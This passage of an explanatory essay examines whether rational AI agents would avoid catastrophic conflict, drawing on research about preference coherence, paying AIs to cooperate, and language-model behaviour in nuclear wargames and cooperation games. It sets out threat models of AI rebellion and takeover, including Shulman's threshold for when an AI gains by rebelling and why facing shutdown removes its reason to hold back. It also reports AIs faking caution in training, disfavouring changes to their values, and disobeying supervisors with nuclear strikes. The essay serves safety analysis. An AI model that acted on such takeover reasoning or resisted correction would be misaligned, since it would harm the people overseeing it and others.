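Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) found evidence that larger language models have more consistent preferences. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500. The outcomes included the model receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

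In the largest models, preferences were circular, like the metal trader's, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Random choices would give about 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are circular. Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome a utility score, and these scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as an expected utility maximiser would.

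These results don't settle the dispute about gaps in preferences. The models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for having no preference. Mazeika and colleagues treated firmer and steadier choices as a sign of completeness, but a better test would be to improve one option slightly, like adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg, and see whether the model changes its answer. They also asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent when it was only responding to the order.

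Models' choices may also not match their stated preferences. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked the option with their highest utility score only a little over 60% of the time.

One result even points towards inconsistency. Larger models' choices between money now and money later fitted hyperbolic discounting better, and the constant discount factor in Thompson's model worse. A hyperbolic discounter might, for example, divide the value of a payment by one plus the number of years it has to wait. It would prefer $100 now to $150 in a year, because the later payment is worth only $75 to it. But it would prefer $150 in six years to $100 in five, because those are worth about $21 and $17. After five years, it would prefer the $100. It might pay to choose the $150 and then pay again to switch to the $100, which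 is another money pump. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether the models would reverse their choices like this.

Consistent preferences can also be alarming. GPT-4o's utility scores implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also rated future changes to their values less favourably, although the researchers found no sign that they actively resisted such changes.

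Both papers may be right. Mazeika and colleagues combined many one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's attempts differed from one another. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. A model could therefore have a stable ranking on average and still act on it unreliably during a long task.

### How inconsistency would change the argument

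An unreliable superintelligence would be worse at finding the best bargain. In the first dispute over territory, both sides preferred peace to war if the split gave A between 50 and 75. Suppose A means to demand 62, but is equally likely to demand 47, 62 or 77. Its demands still average 62, but a third of the time it asks for more than B will accept and starts a war. Another third of the time it settles for less than a war would have given it.

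Unreliability would also hinder an agent whose goal was ruinous for people. If a plan to seize control has 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole plan works about 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it works about 82% of the time. An agent that could notice and fix its mistakes would do better. The same skill would make it a better negotiator, so people can't count on a superintelligence that is reliable enough to keep the peace being too unreliable to take over.

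An agent that has good goals and rarely makes mistakes could still cause a catastrophe by accident. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 important decisions a year, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of going disastrously wrong. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 10%.

Random mistakes are easier to guard against than a wrong goal. If three copies of an AI each make the wrong choice 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting won't help if all three share the same wrong goal. It also helps only if the copies vote before they do anything irreversible, and an AI that feared a surprise attack might not wait.

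## Why a consistent agent may still take a reckless gamble

An agent with consistent preferences can still stake everything on a gamble it will probably lose. Suppose it must choose between 1,000 units of resources for certain and a 5% chance of 1,000,000, with nothing if the gamble fails. An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount expects 50,000 units from the gamble, so it gambles. A more cautious agent might get a utility of log₁₀(1 + x) from x units, which means each extra unit matters less than the last. For this agent, the certain 1,000 units are worth 3.0 and the gamble is worth 0.05 × 6 = 0.30, so it declines the gamble.

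Both agents satisfy the axioms of expected utility. They differ in their risk attitude, which is how an agent weighs a gamble against a guaranteed amount equal to the gamble's average payoff. Rationality doesn't determine an agent's risk attitude, any more than it determines whether the agent wants paperclips.

The cautious agent's choice changes if the alternative to gambling is shutdown instead of a sure 1,000. Shutdown leaves the agent with nothing, which is worth log₁₀(1) = 0, and the gamble is still worth 0.30, so the cautious agent gambles too. If the gamble is an attempt to seize control from people, success is a catastrophe for them, and the agent loses nothing by failing because obeying would also have left it with nothing.

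### What would make it hold back

The claim that some option short of catastrophe always looks better holds only if someone can offer that option. The cautious agent would take anything over about 1 unit instead of the gamble, but the agent that values resources in proportion to their amount would need more than 50,000.

The agent also has to believe the offer. If the cautious agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that people will keep their word, they must promise it about 1,000 units, since 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30. At 5%, they must promise the full million.

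Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, analyses rebellion by AIs in these terms. An AI's choice depends on how much it values cooperation (C), successful aggression (S) and failed aggression (F). It does better by rebelling when its chance of success is above

(C − F) / (S − F).

With 1,000,000 units for success and nothing for failure, the thresholds are:

| What cooperation brings | Values resources in proportion | Cautious agent |
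|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 units | 0.001% | 17% |
| Shutdown | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |

Shulman suggests that if developers can't make AIs robustly safe, they could still reduce the danger by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between C and S. A policy of shutting down every AI with the wrong goals may be sensible for other reasons, but it increases the danger, because an AI that already has such goals and expects people to find out has nothing to lose by gambling.

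### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

The cautious agent's utility has no upper limit, so it would still give up the sure 1,000 for a gamble with a large enough prize. At a 5% chance of success, the prize would have to be above 10⁶⁰ units. A smaller chance would require a larger prize, but some prize would always be enough.

A bounded utility function has a maximum value. If that maximum is 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent already has something worth 0.9, it will refuse any gamble with less than a 90% chance of success, however big the prize.

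Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. A timid one allows an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.

Suppose an agent has a guaranteed prize and is repeatedly offered a trade that multiplies the prize by 1,000 but cuts the chance of winning by 1%. Each trade looks good on its own, but after 1,000 of them the chance of winning is about one in 23,000. An agent that likes every trade and has transitive preferences must prefer that remote chance of an enormous prize to the guaranteed one. If it refuses a trade, it gives up a prize 1,000 times larger to avoid a 1% cut in its chance of winning.

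Francis's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win.

A reckless superintelligence could give up a secure and comfortable arrangement with people for a one in a billion chance of something vast. Timidity about gains therefore seems the lesser fault for the people living alongside it, but an agent that is timid about gains can still let tiny chances of enormous losses dominate its choices. This matters for the main proposal to make AIs cautious.

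### Paying AIs not to rebel

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill propose training AIs to be cautious about resources and then paying them to cooperate. The payments are insurance in case the AIs turn out to have the wrong goals. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate, and it probably wouldn't believe the offer.

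The utility function they recommend is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its caution. However large w is, utility stays below 1. With α at 0.01, a 50% chance of everything is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay up, a promise of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), which is just over 0.5, so it cooperates. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, $394 is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

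Let q be the chance, in the AI's view, that people will pay, and p its chance of a successful rebellion. Whatever the prize for rebelling, the AI will cooperate for any payment above

(1/α) × ln(q / (q − p)).

If p is 0.5, raising q from 0.51 to 0.9 cuts the payment to about $81. As q falls towards p, the payment grows without limit. Once q is below p, the AI will rebel for a large enough prize, whatever people promise.

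This means the scheme can't restrain a superintelligence that is practically certain to win. Thornley and MacAskill accept this. They have in mind earlier AIs that might fail. People could pay these AIs to reveal their real goals or to help align later systems.

More caution isn't always better. Suppose an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, it cooperates. If α is 0.1, it steals, because theft has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperation only 0.51.

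The recommended function also has no lower bound. A loss of 2,000 units has a utility of about −485 million, so even a one in 100 million chance of that loss outweighs a near-certainty of unlimited gains. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an AI that had this attitude to risk and cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct, to guard against a tiny risk of an even worse fate. They advise companies not to combine this kind of caution with the sole goal of maximising welfare.

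### Whether training can make AIs cautious

One proposed training method is to offer an AI real choices, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and reward whichever choice fits the intended degree of caution. The AI keeps what it wins and can spend it, subject to safety checks.

Training an AI to be cautious with money should, if it works, change more than its attitude to money. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and can turn each dollar into the same number of paperclips, has no reason to be cautious with dollars. To become cautious, it would have to change what it wants, believe something false about what money can buy, or act against its own goal. Thornley and MacAskill expect the goal to change, because having the false belief or acting against its goal would make the AI perform badly elsewhere in training.

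Some current models already show a little caution, which grows with the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the share of a gamble's average value that models would give up for certainty. Between the lowest stakes and $10 million, that share rose from about 5% to roughly 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from near zero to about 8% for GPT 5.6 Sol. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed near zero at all stakes. The researchers aren't sure why the larger models respond to the stakes, but the models may be copying a human pattern in their training data.

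A small payment wouldn't deter an AI with that much caution from rebelling. An AI that gave up 15% of a gamble's expected value for certainty would value an even chance of controlling everything as highly as a guaranteed 42.5% of everything. A modest wage could be enough only if the AI kept growing more cautious as the stakes rose well beyond those tested.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training the general character of models with 9 to 31 billion parameters could make them cautious in situations unlike those they trained on. The amount of training text had the largest effect. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for people to buy the models' cooperation. Thornley and MacAskill also report early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.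 Imperfect caution is a serious weakness if an AI gets many chances to rebel and needs to succeed only once.

### Objections to making AIs cautious

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* worry that cautious AIs would wait until a takeover was likely to succeed, whereas a bolder AI might try too early and fail, which would warn people. Thornley replies that even a bolder AI would need some real chance of success before it tried, perhaps more than 1%, so people would have to accept that risk to get the warning. He would rather get it by giving a cautious AI some money and seeing what it buys. One critic answers that a failed takeover would persuade far more people than an AI that spent its money on paperclips.

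Boldness probably wouldn't produce these early failures reliably, either. Even a bold AI would wait if it expected its chances to improve and didn't expect anyone to replace it in the meantime.

Alex Mallen, another critic in the thread, thinks payment will buy only work that people can measure, which is a problem for safety research. Thornley suggests deferring the payment until people can judge the work. In the earlier example, the AI would then need a promise of about $633 in five years instead of $394 now, and it would have to believe that people would still be around and willing to pay. Mallen adds that an AI might fake caution during training. He sees the proposal as a possible backup plan if developers can't pause, for AIs with less than about an 80% chance of taking over.

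A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* asks why developers who could make a superintelligence cautious couldn't also give it good goals. The best answer is that caution is easier to train. Trainers can calculate exactly which gamble a cautious agent should choose, but they may be unable to tell whether millions of lines of code do what they asked for. Caution also helps whether the AI wants to make paperclips or something else. Even so, nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world.

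A superintelligence with millions of copies might also conclude that it should be less cautious. Many cautious agents would refuse a single favourable bet but accept a long series of such bets, because the wins and losses would tend to balance out. This argument gives an agent with the recommended utility function no reason to become bolder, because if it refuses a bet once, it also refuses any number of independent repeats.

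### Spite and refusal to settle

All these offers depend on the agent wanting something people can give it. Clifton calls spite, unforgivingness and a liking for risk "conflict-prone preferences" because all three shrink the bargaining range.

In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, war was worth 50 to A and 25 to B. Suppose each side now subtracts from its own payoff a fraction s of whatever the other side gets. The range becomes:

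| Spite on both sides (s) | A's share in a deal both prefer to war | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 75 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 55 to 70 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 58.3 to 66.7 | 8.3 |
| 1 | None | 0 |

In general, the width is the total cost of war multiplied by (1 − s) / (1 + s). At s = 1, each side cares only about the gap between its outcome and the other's, so no deal can benefit both. Milder spite leaves some room for a deal, but a small mistake about the other side's strength or a small shift in power can then cause a war.

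A liking for risk can also leave no split of the territory that both sides prefer to war. Suppose each side's utility is the square of its share, and A has a 60% chance of winning everything. If war destroyed nothing, A would want at least 77% of the territory instead of fighting, and B would want at least 63%, which together exceed the whole. War would have to destroy about 29% of the territory before any split suited both. The two sides could still avoid the destruction by drawing lots, provided the loser was bound to accept the result.

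Drawing lots wouldn't help with an unforgiving agent, because it won't accept a loss. If A insists on 70 and B insists on 40, they fight. Clifton notes that two such agents behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. So thinking for longer before committing wouldn't have prevented the fight.

Clifton warns that training which rewards agents for beating their opponents could produce spite without anyone intending it, much as evolution may have done in animals. Suppose two agents each have 10 points, and one can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. This is a bad move if training rewards total points, but a good one if training keeps whichever agent is ahead, because the agent would then lead 9 to 7.

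The incentive to harm rivals is strongest in small groups. If training compares each agent's score with the average of its n rivals, lowering one rival's score by 3 points lowers that average by 3/n. An agent therefore benefits from giving up a point to do this only when it has fewer than three rivals. A developer that trains agents in pairs may therefore be making this incentive as strong as possible.

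Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward such preferences, as long as this doesn't make the agents less competitive. Agents could still pick up these preferences from human behaviour. An AI that learns what people want by watching them in disputes could mistake a grudge they would later regret for something they really value.

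## What language models do in simulated crises and cooperation games

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and on rare occasions with nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive.

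### A nuclear crisis between two models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the other's next move and publicly announce an intended action. Then, at the same time, each privately chooses its real action, which can differ from the one it announced. The 30 possible actions run from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scores each action from −95 to 1,000 but shows the models only descriptions. The side that escalates more gains territory in proportion to how much further it escalated, and a large enough lead wins the game.

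Payne counts 14 games for each model, because a game against its own copy counts twice. These are the shares in which the model reached each level:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
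| Full strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row can overstate nuclear use, because a threat to destroy cities scores 850 even if nobody has fired a nuclear weapon. The same problem affects the claim, repeated by War on the Rocks, that 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use.

The last row represents three attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario that described an enemy strike as imminent. The simulation's accident rule produced the other two. When a model chooses a nuclear-level action, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the game replaces it with one that is one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in one game and a series of tactical strikes (725) in another, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities.

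A LessWrong post called *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the way Payne designed and interpreted this rule. Its title is the conclusion you would reach if you generalised to the real world from two accidental attacks and one deliberate one. The two accidental attacks show the danger of stopping one step short of total war when an accident could cause further escalation. They don't show that GPT-5.2 would choose to destroy cities, because Payne chose the odds of an accident and the rule can only make an action more extreme.

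Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the model that had the accident knew about it, and no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. This is another case of the hidden information problem, since a model that had escalated on purpose could also have claimed it was an accident.

Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

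GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one, though the accidents inflate the second figure somewhat. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models without a deadline and won 75% with one. On the last turn of a game it was losing, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, so it gambled as an agent with nothing to lose would.

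### What the game rewarded

The scoring explains much of why the concessions went unused, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. If one side chooses 125 and the other returns to its starting positions, which scores 0, the gap is 125. If the other side proposes a ceasefire, which scores −15, the gap is 140. A concession therefore always loses more ground on that turn than returning to starting positions, and it can help only if it persuades the opponent to hold back later.

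Payne's game also left out most of what makes a bargain attractive in Fearon's model, where a deal spares both sides the losses of war. Fighting wore down the armies in the game, but territory decided the winner and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so a deal could save hardly anything. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether models would find a settlement that both sides preferred to war, because no such settlement was possible under the game's scoring.

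The models may still have cared about things the score left out. Claude often threatened to destroy cities, a move that scores 850, but never went higher. It described this threat as a way to show resolve without using strategic weapons. When GPT-5.2 ordered the tactical strikes, it said they should avoid population centres.

The effect of the deadline is hard to isolate because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. In another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders, and "all options must be considered". The scenarios without deadlines were about keeping allies or about a rising power challenging a declining one. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the stakes as well as to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two. Doing so would require running the same scenario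 with and without a deadline.

There were also few games. Claude played a leader 14 times and never started a full nuclear war. If it had a 15% chance of starting one in each game, it would still avoid doing so in all 14 about 10% of the time. GPT-5.2's two medians come from only six and eight results.

The models were also playing characters. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so a model that threatened nuclear war in that role may have been playing the character as described. But Payne had each model play both leaders and found that its style stayed much the same, which suggests that the role doesn't fully explain its behavior. All three models now have successors.

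In League and Dawson's wargame (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026), two nuclear-armed AI players with a long-standing border dispute got through several turns of crisis without going to war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson had expected escalation because of what Rivera and Payne had found.

### How often a model changes its answer

A model whose choices reflect a settled attitude to nuclear weapons should give much the same answer when asked the same question again. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. The researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's role and asked every question five times, with the options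 in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers, and Claude never did. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

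These rates are far lower than in Payne's game, probably more because of differences between the tests than between the models. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no opponent to beat or territory to win. Their test was limited because it offered a fixed list of options, had no human answers for comparison, and couldn't show what a model would do after several turns of provocation.

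The models' answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, a government that consults it five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

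Consistency didn't guarantee restraint, though. Gemini was the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Models chose a nuclear option far more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). This difference may partly reflect real policy, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models.

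### The same decision in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that changing the language of the question could matter much more. Nine models each advised a fictional country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Alpha has nuclear weapons and Beta doesn't, so a launch destroys Beta and wins the game with no risk of retaliation. The models were told that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or morality.

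Touchent varied how much of the resource each side held and ran every version 30 times in each language. The table shows how often four of the models launched, first in English and then in Japanese:

| | Alpha is losing, 10% to 55% | Tied at 30% each | Alpha is winning, 55% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
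| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

The last column is the most relevant to the optimists' argument. Each side chooses a level of pressure and gains ground only if its level is higher than the other's. Beta can't go above level 8, so Alpha can be certain of winning by choosing level 8. Launching adds nothing to the goal the model was given, so an agent that gave human lives any weight would hold back. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs. It explained one launch by saying that any other move could leave "residual uncertainty", but there was no uncertainty about who would win. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said that its mission was to maximise control of the resource, although its instructions were only to control more than Beta did.

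The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Sonnet the winning position in English, it launched 93% of the time if told to reason in English and 37% of the time if told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, Sonnet often brought up moral duty or the millions who would die. It sometimes did this in English too. In the English runs without an instruction about reasoning, it launched in 1 of the 13 in which it used moral words and 11 of the 17 in which it didn't.

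Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may explain the difference, but he can't inspect the training data. The translation, done by another Claude model, may also have affected the results, although Gemini Pro 3.1 showed a similar drop when Alpha was winning. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language.

A rational agent with the same facts and goal should make the same decision whichever language it thinks in. Sonnet's decision depended on the language, so its behaviour in English wasn't a reliable guide to any fixed preference. This fits the earlier finding that models can make orderly choices on average but still act inconsistently.

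### Sharing a lake

Many real dangers come from people using up a shared resource rather than from a contest that one side wins, such as a nuclear crisis. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, models play fishermen who decide each month how much to catch and then discuss it.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version without the discussion, in which five fishermen share a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5. If the fishermen take 10 each, the 50 left grow back to 100, so they can do the same every month. Taking 20 each would double their catch for one month but leave no fish.

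If only one fisherman takes 20, 40 are left and they grow back to 80. The group can restore the lake if each takes 6 the next month. Over the two months, the greedy fisherman catches 26 instead of 20, and the others catch 16 each. So a selfish agent gains by overfishing once if the others help to repair the damage, but everyone loses if they all try it.

Few of the models in the 2024 study kept the fish alive. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the failures happened because the models didn't work out the long-term consequences of their catches. Better reasoning should help prevent such failures.

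The ability to make rules may not be enough to save a group when survival requires a sacrifice. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents fish from a shared lake and can write rules as short computer programs, then vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for taking too much, transfer fish between agents or expel someone from the group. In the hardest version, the lake can't feed all five. The agents readily wrote rules that would have saved the group by expelling members, but they almost never passed them.

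Unlike Tanya and Cinque, these agents could make an agreement binding, but they usually didn't. Their refusal to expel anyone can lead to a collapse that harms everybody, even though it may look humane. The researchers were able to make the agents more or less willing to sacrifice members, so the result may depend on the agents' setup.

### Whether more reasoning brings more cooperation

A public-goods game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with more players. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is shared equally. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and the pot grows by 60%. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. But a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token they put in, so each does better by keeping their own tokens, whatever the others do. If nobody contributes, they all end up with 20.

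Several experiments suggest that reasoning makes models less generous in this game. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered at once, but much less often when it reasoned step by step first. Game theory would predict this lower cooperation from a selfish player in a single round.

But free-riding can leave the players worse off as a group. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied a version of the game in which players could join an institution with the power to punish those who didn't contribute. Reasoning models free-rode much more often than traditional models, which hardly ever did. They also joined the institution less and earned less in total.

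Both studies used older models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, with more encouraging results. These models tended to respond more to their partner's behavior than models without reasoning did. Unlike the models without reasoning, they also cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was each player's best choice whatever the other did. The three models differed in the last round of the main game, when they had no future cooperation to protect.

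In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents shared a goal and could help one another without giving anything up, yet some deliberately withheld help. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, was especially likely to write about leverage and bargaining position. It treated a joint task as a negotiation, although it had nothing to gain from negotiating. This behavior is harder to explain than the earlier results, which would fit together if reasoning simply brought a model's play closer to what the game rewards, whether cooperation or defection.

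More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent catastrophic choices in simulations either. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that better reasoning didn't reduce catastrophic behaviour. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. In Touchent's experiment, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its analysis in English raised its launch rate in the winning position from 40% to 93%.

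How often a language model cooperates may depend more on which company made it than on how well it reasons. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies had become similarly good at competitive games but differed greatly in how often they cooperated. Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. The more cooperative models didn't ask for less when bargaining, so a high cooperation rate doesn't mean a model will make modest demands in a dispute.

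The behaviour of a company's models also changes quickly. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and analysed nearly 32,000 decisions by language models. Payne reports that OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, which proved disastrous among hostile opponents. Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated and retaliated against those who defected, and Claude adapted to its opponents. A year later, OpenAI's newest small models were among the least cooperative. The games and models were different, but a prediction based on the earlier result would have been badly wrong.

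### From these models to a superintelligence

None of these experiments can refute the claim that a sufficiently rational agent would avoid a damaging war, because a defender can reply that the models weren't rational enough. Touchent's results support that reply, since GPT-5.2 gave a bad reason for an attack it didn't need. But the experiments are evidence against the hope that models will automatically become more restrained as they get better at reasoning. If anything, they suggest that restraint depends on the goals that a model's training and instructions give it, which is roughly what we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

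A model might also act differently if it believed the stakes were real. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike. Games may therefore make models look more dangerous than they are. A more capable system that recognised the test could instead look safer than it is.

The experiments are most relevant to the period before superintelligence, when governments may rely on similar models for advice. A superintelligence's decision about a nuclear attack might no longer depend on the language it was thinking in. It might also be able to prove its strength or bind itself to a deal, which the players in Payne's game couldn't do.

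A better test would make war harmful to both sides and run the same crisis on several generations of models, with and without a way to make promises binding. If stronger models made peace only when promises were binding, that would support Fearon's view that intelligence alone doesn't solve the commitment problem. If they fought even with binding promises and no secrets, the cause would have to be something else, such as their goals or demands they had committed to too early.
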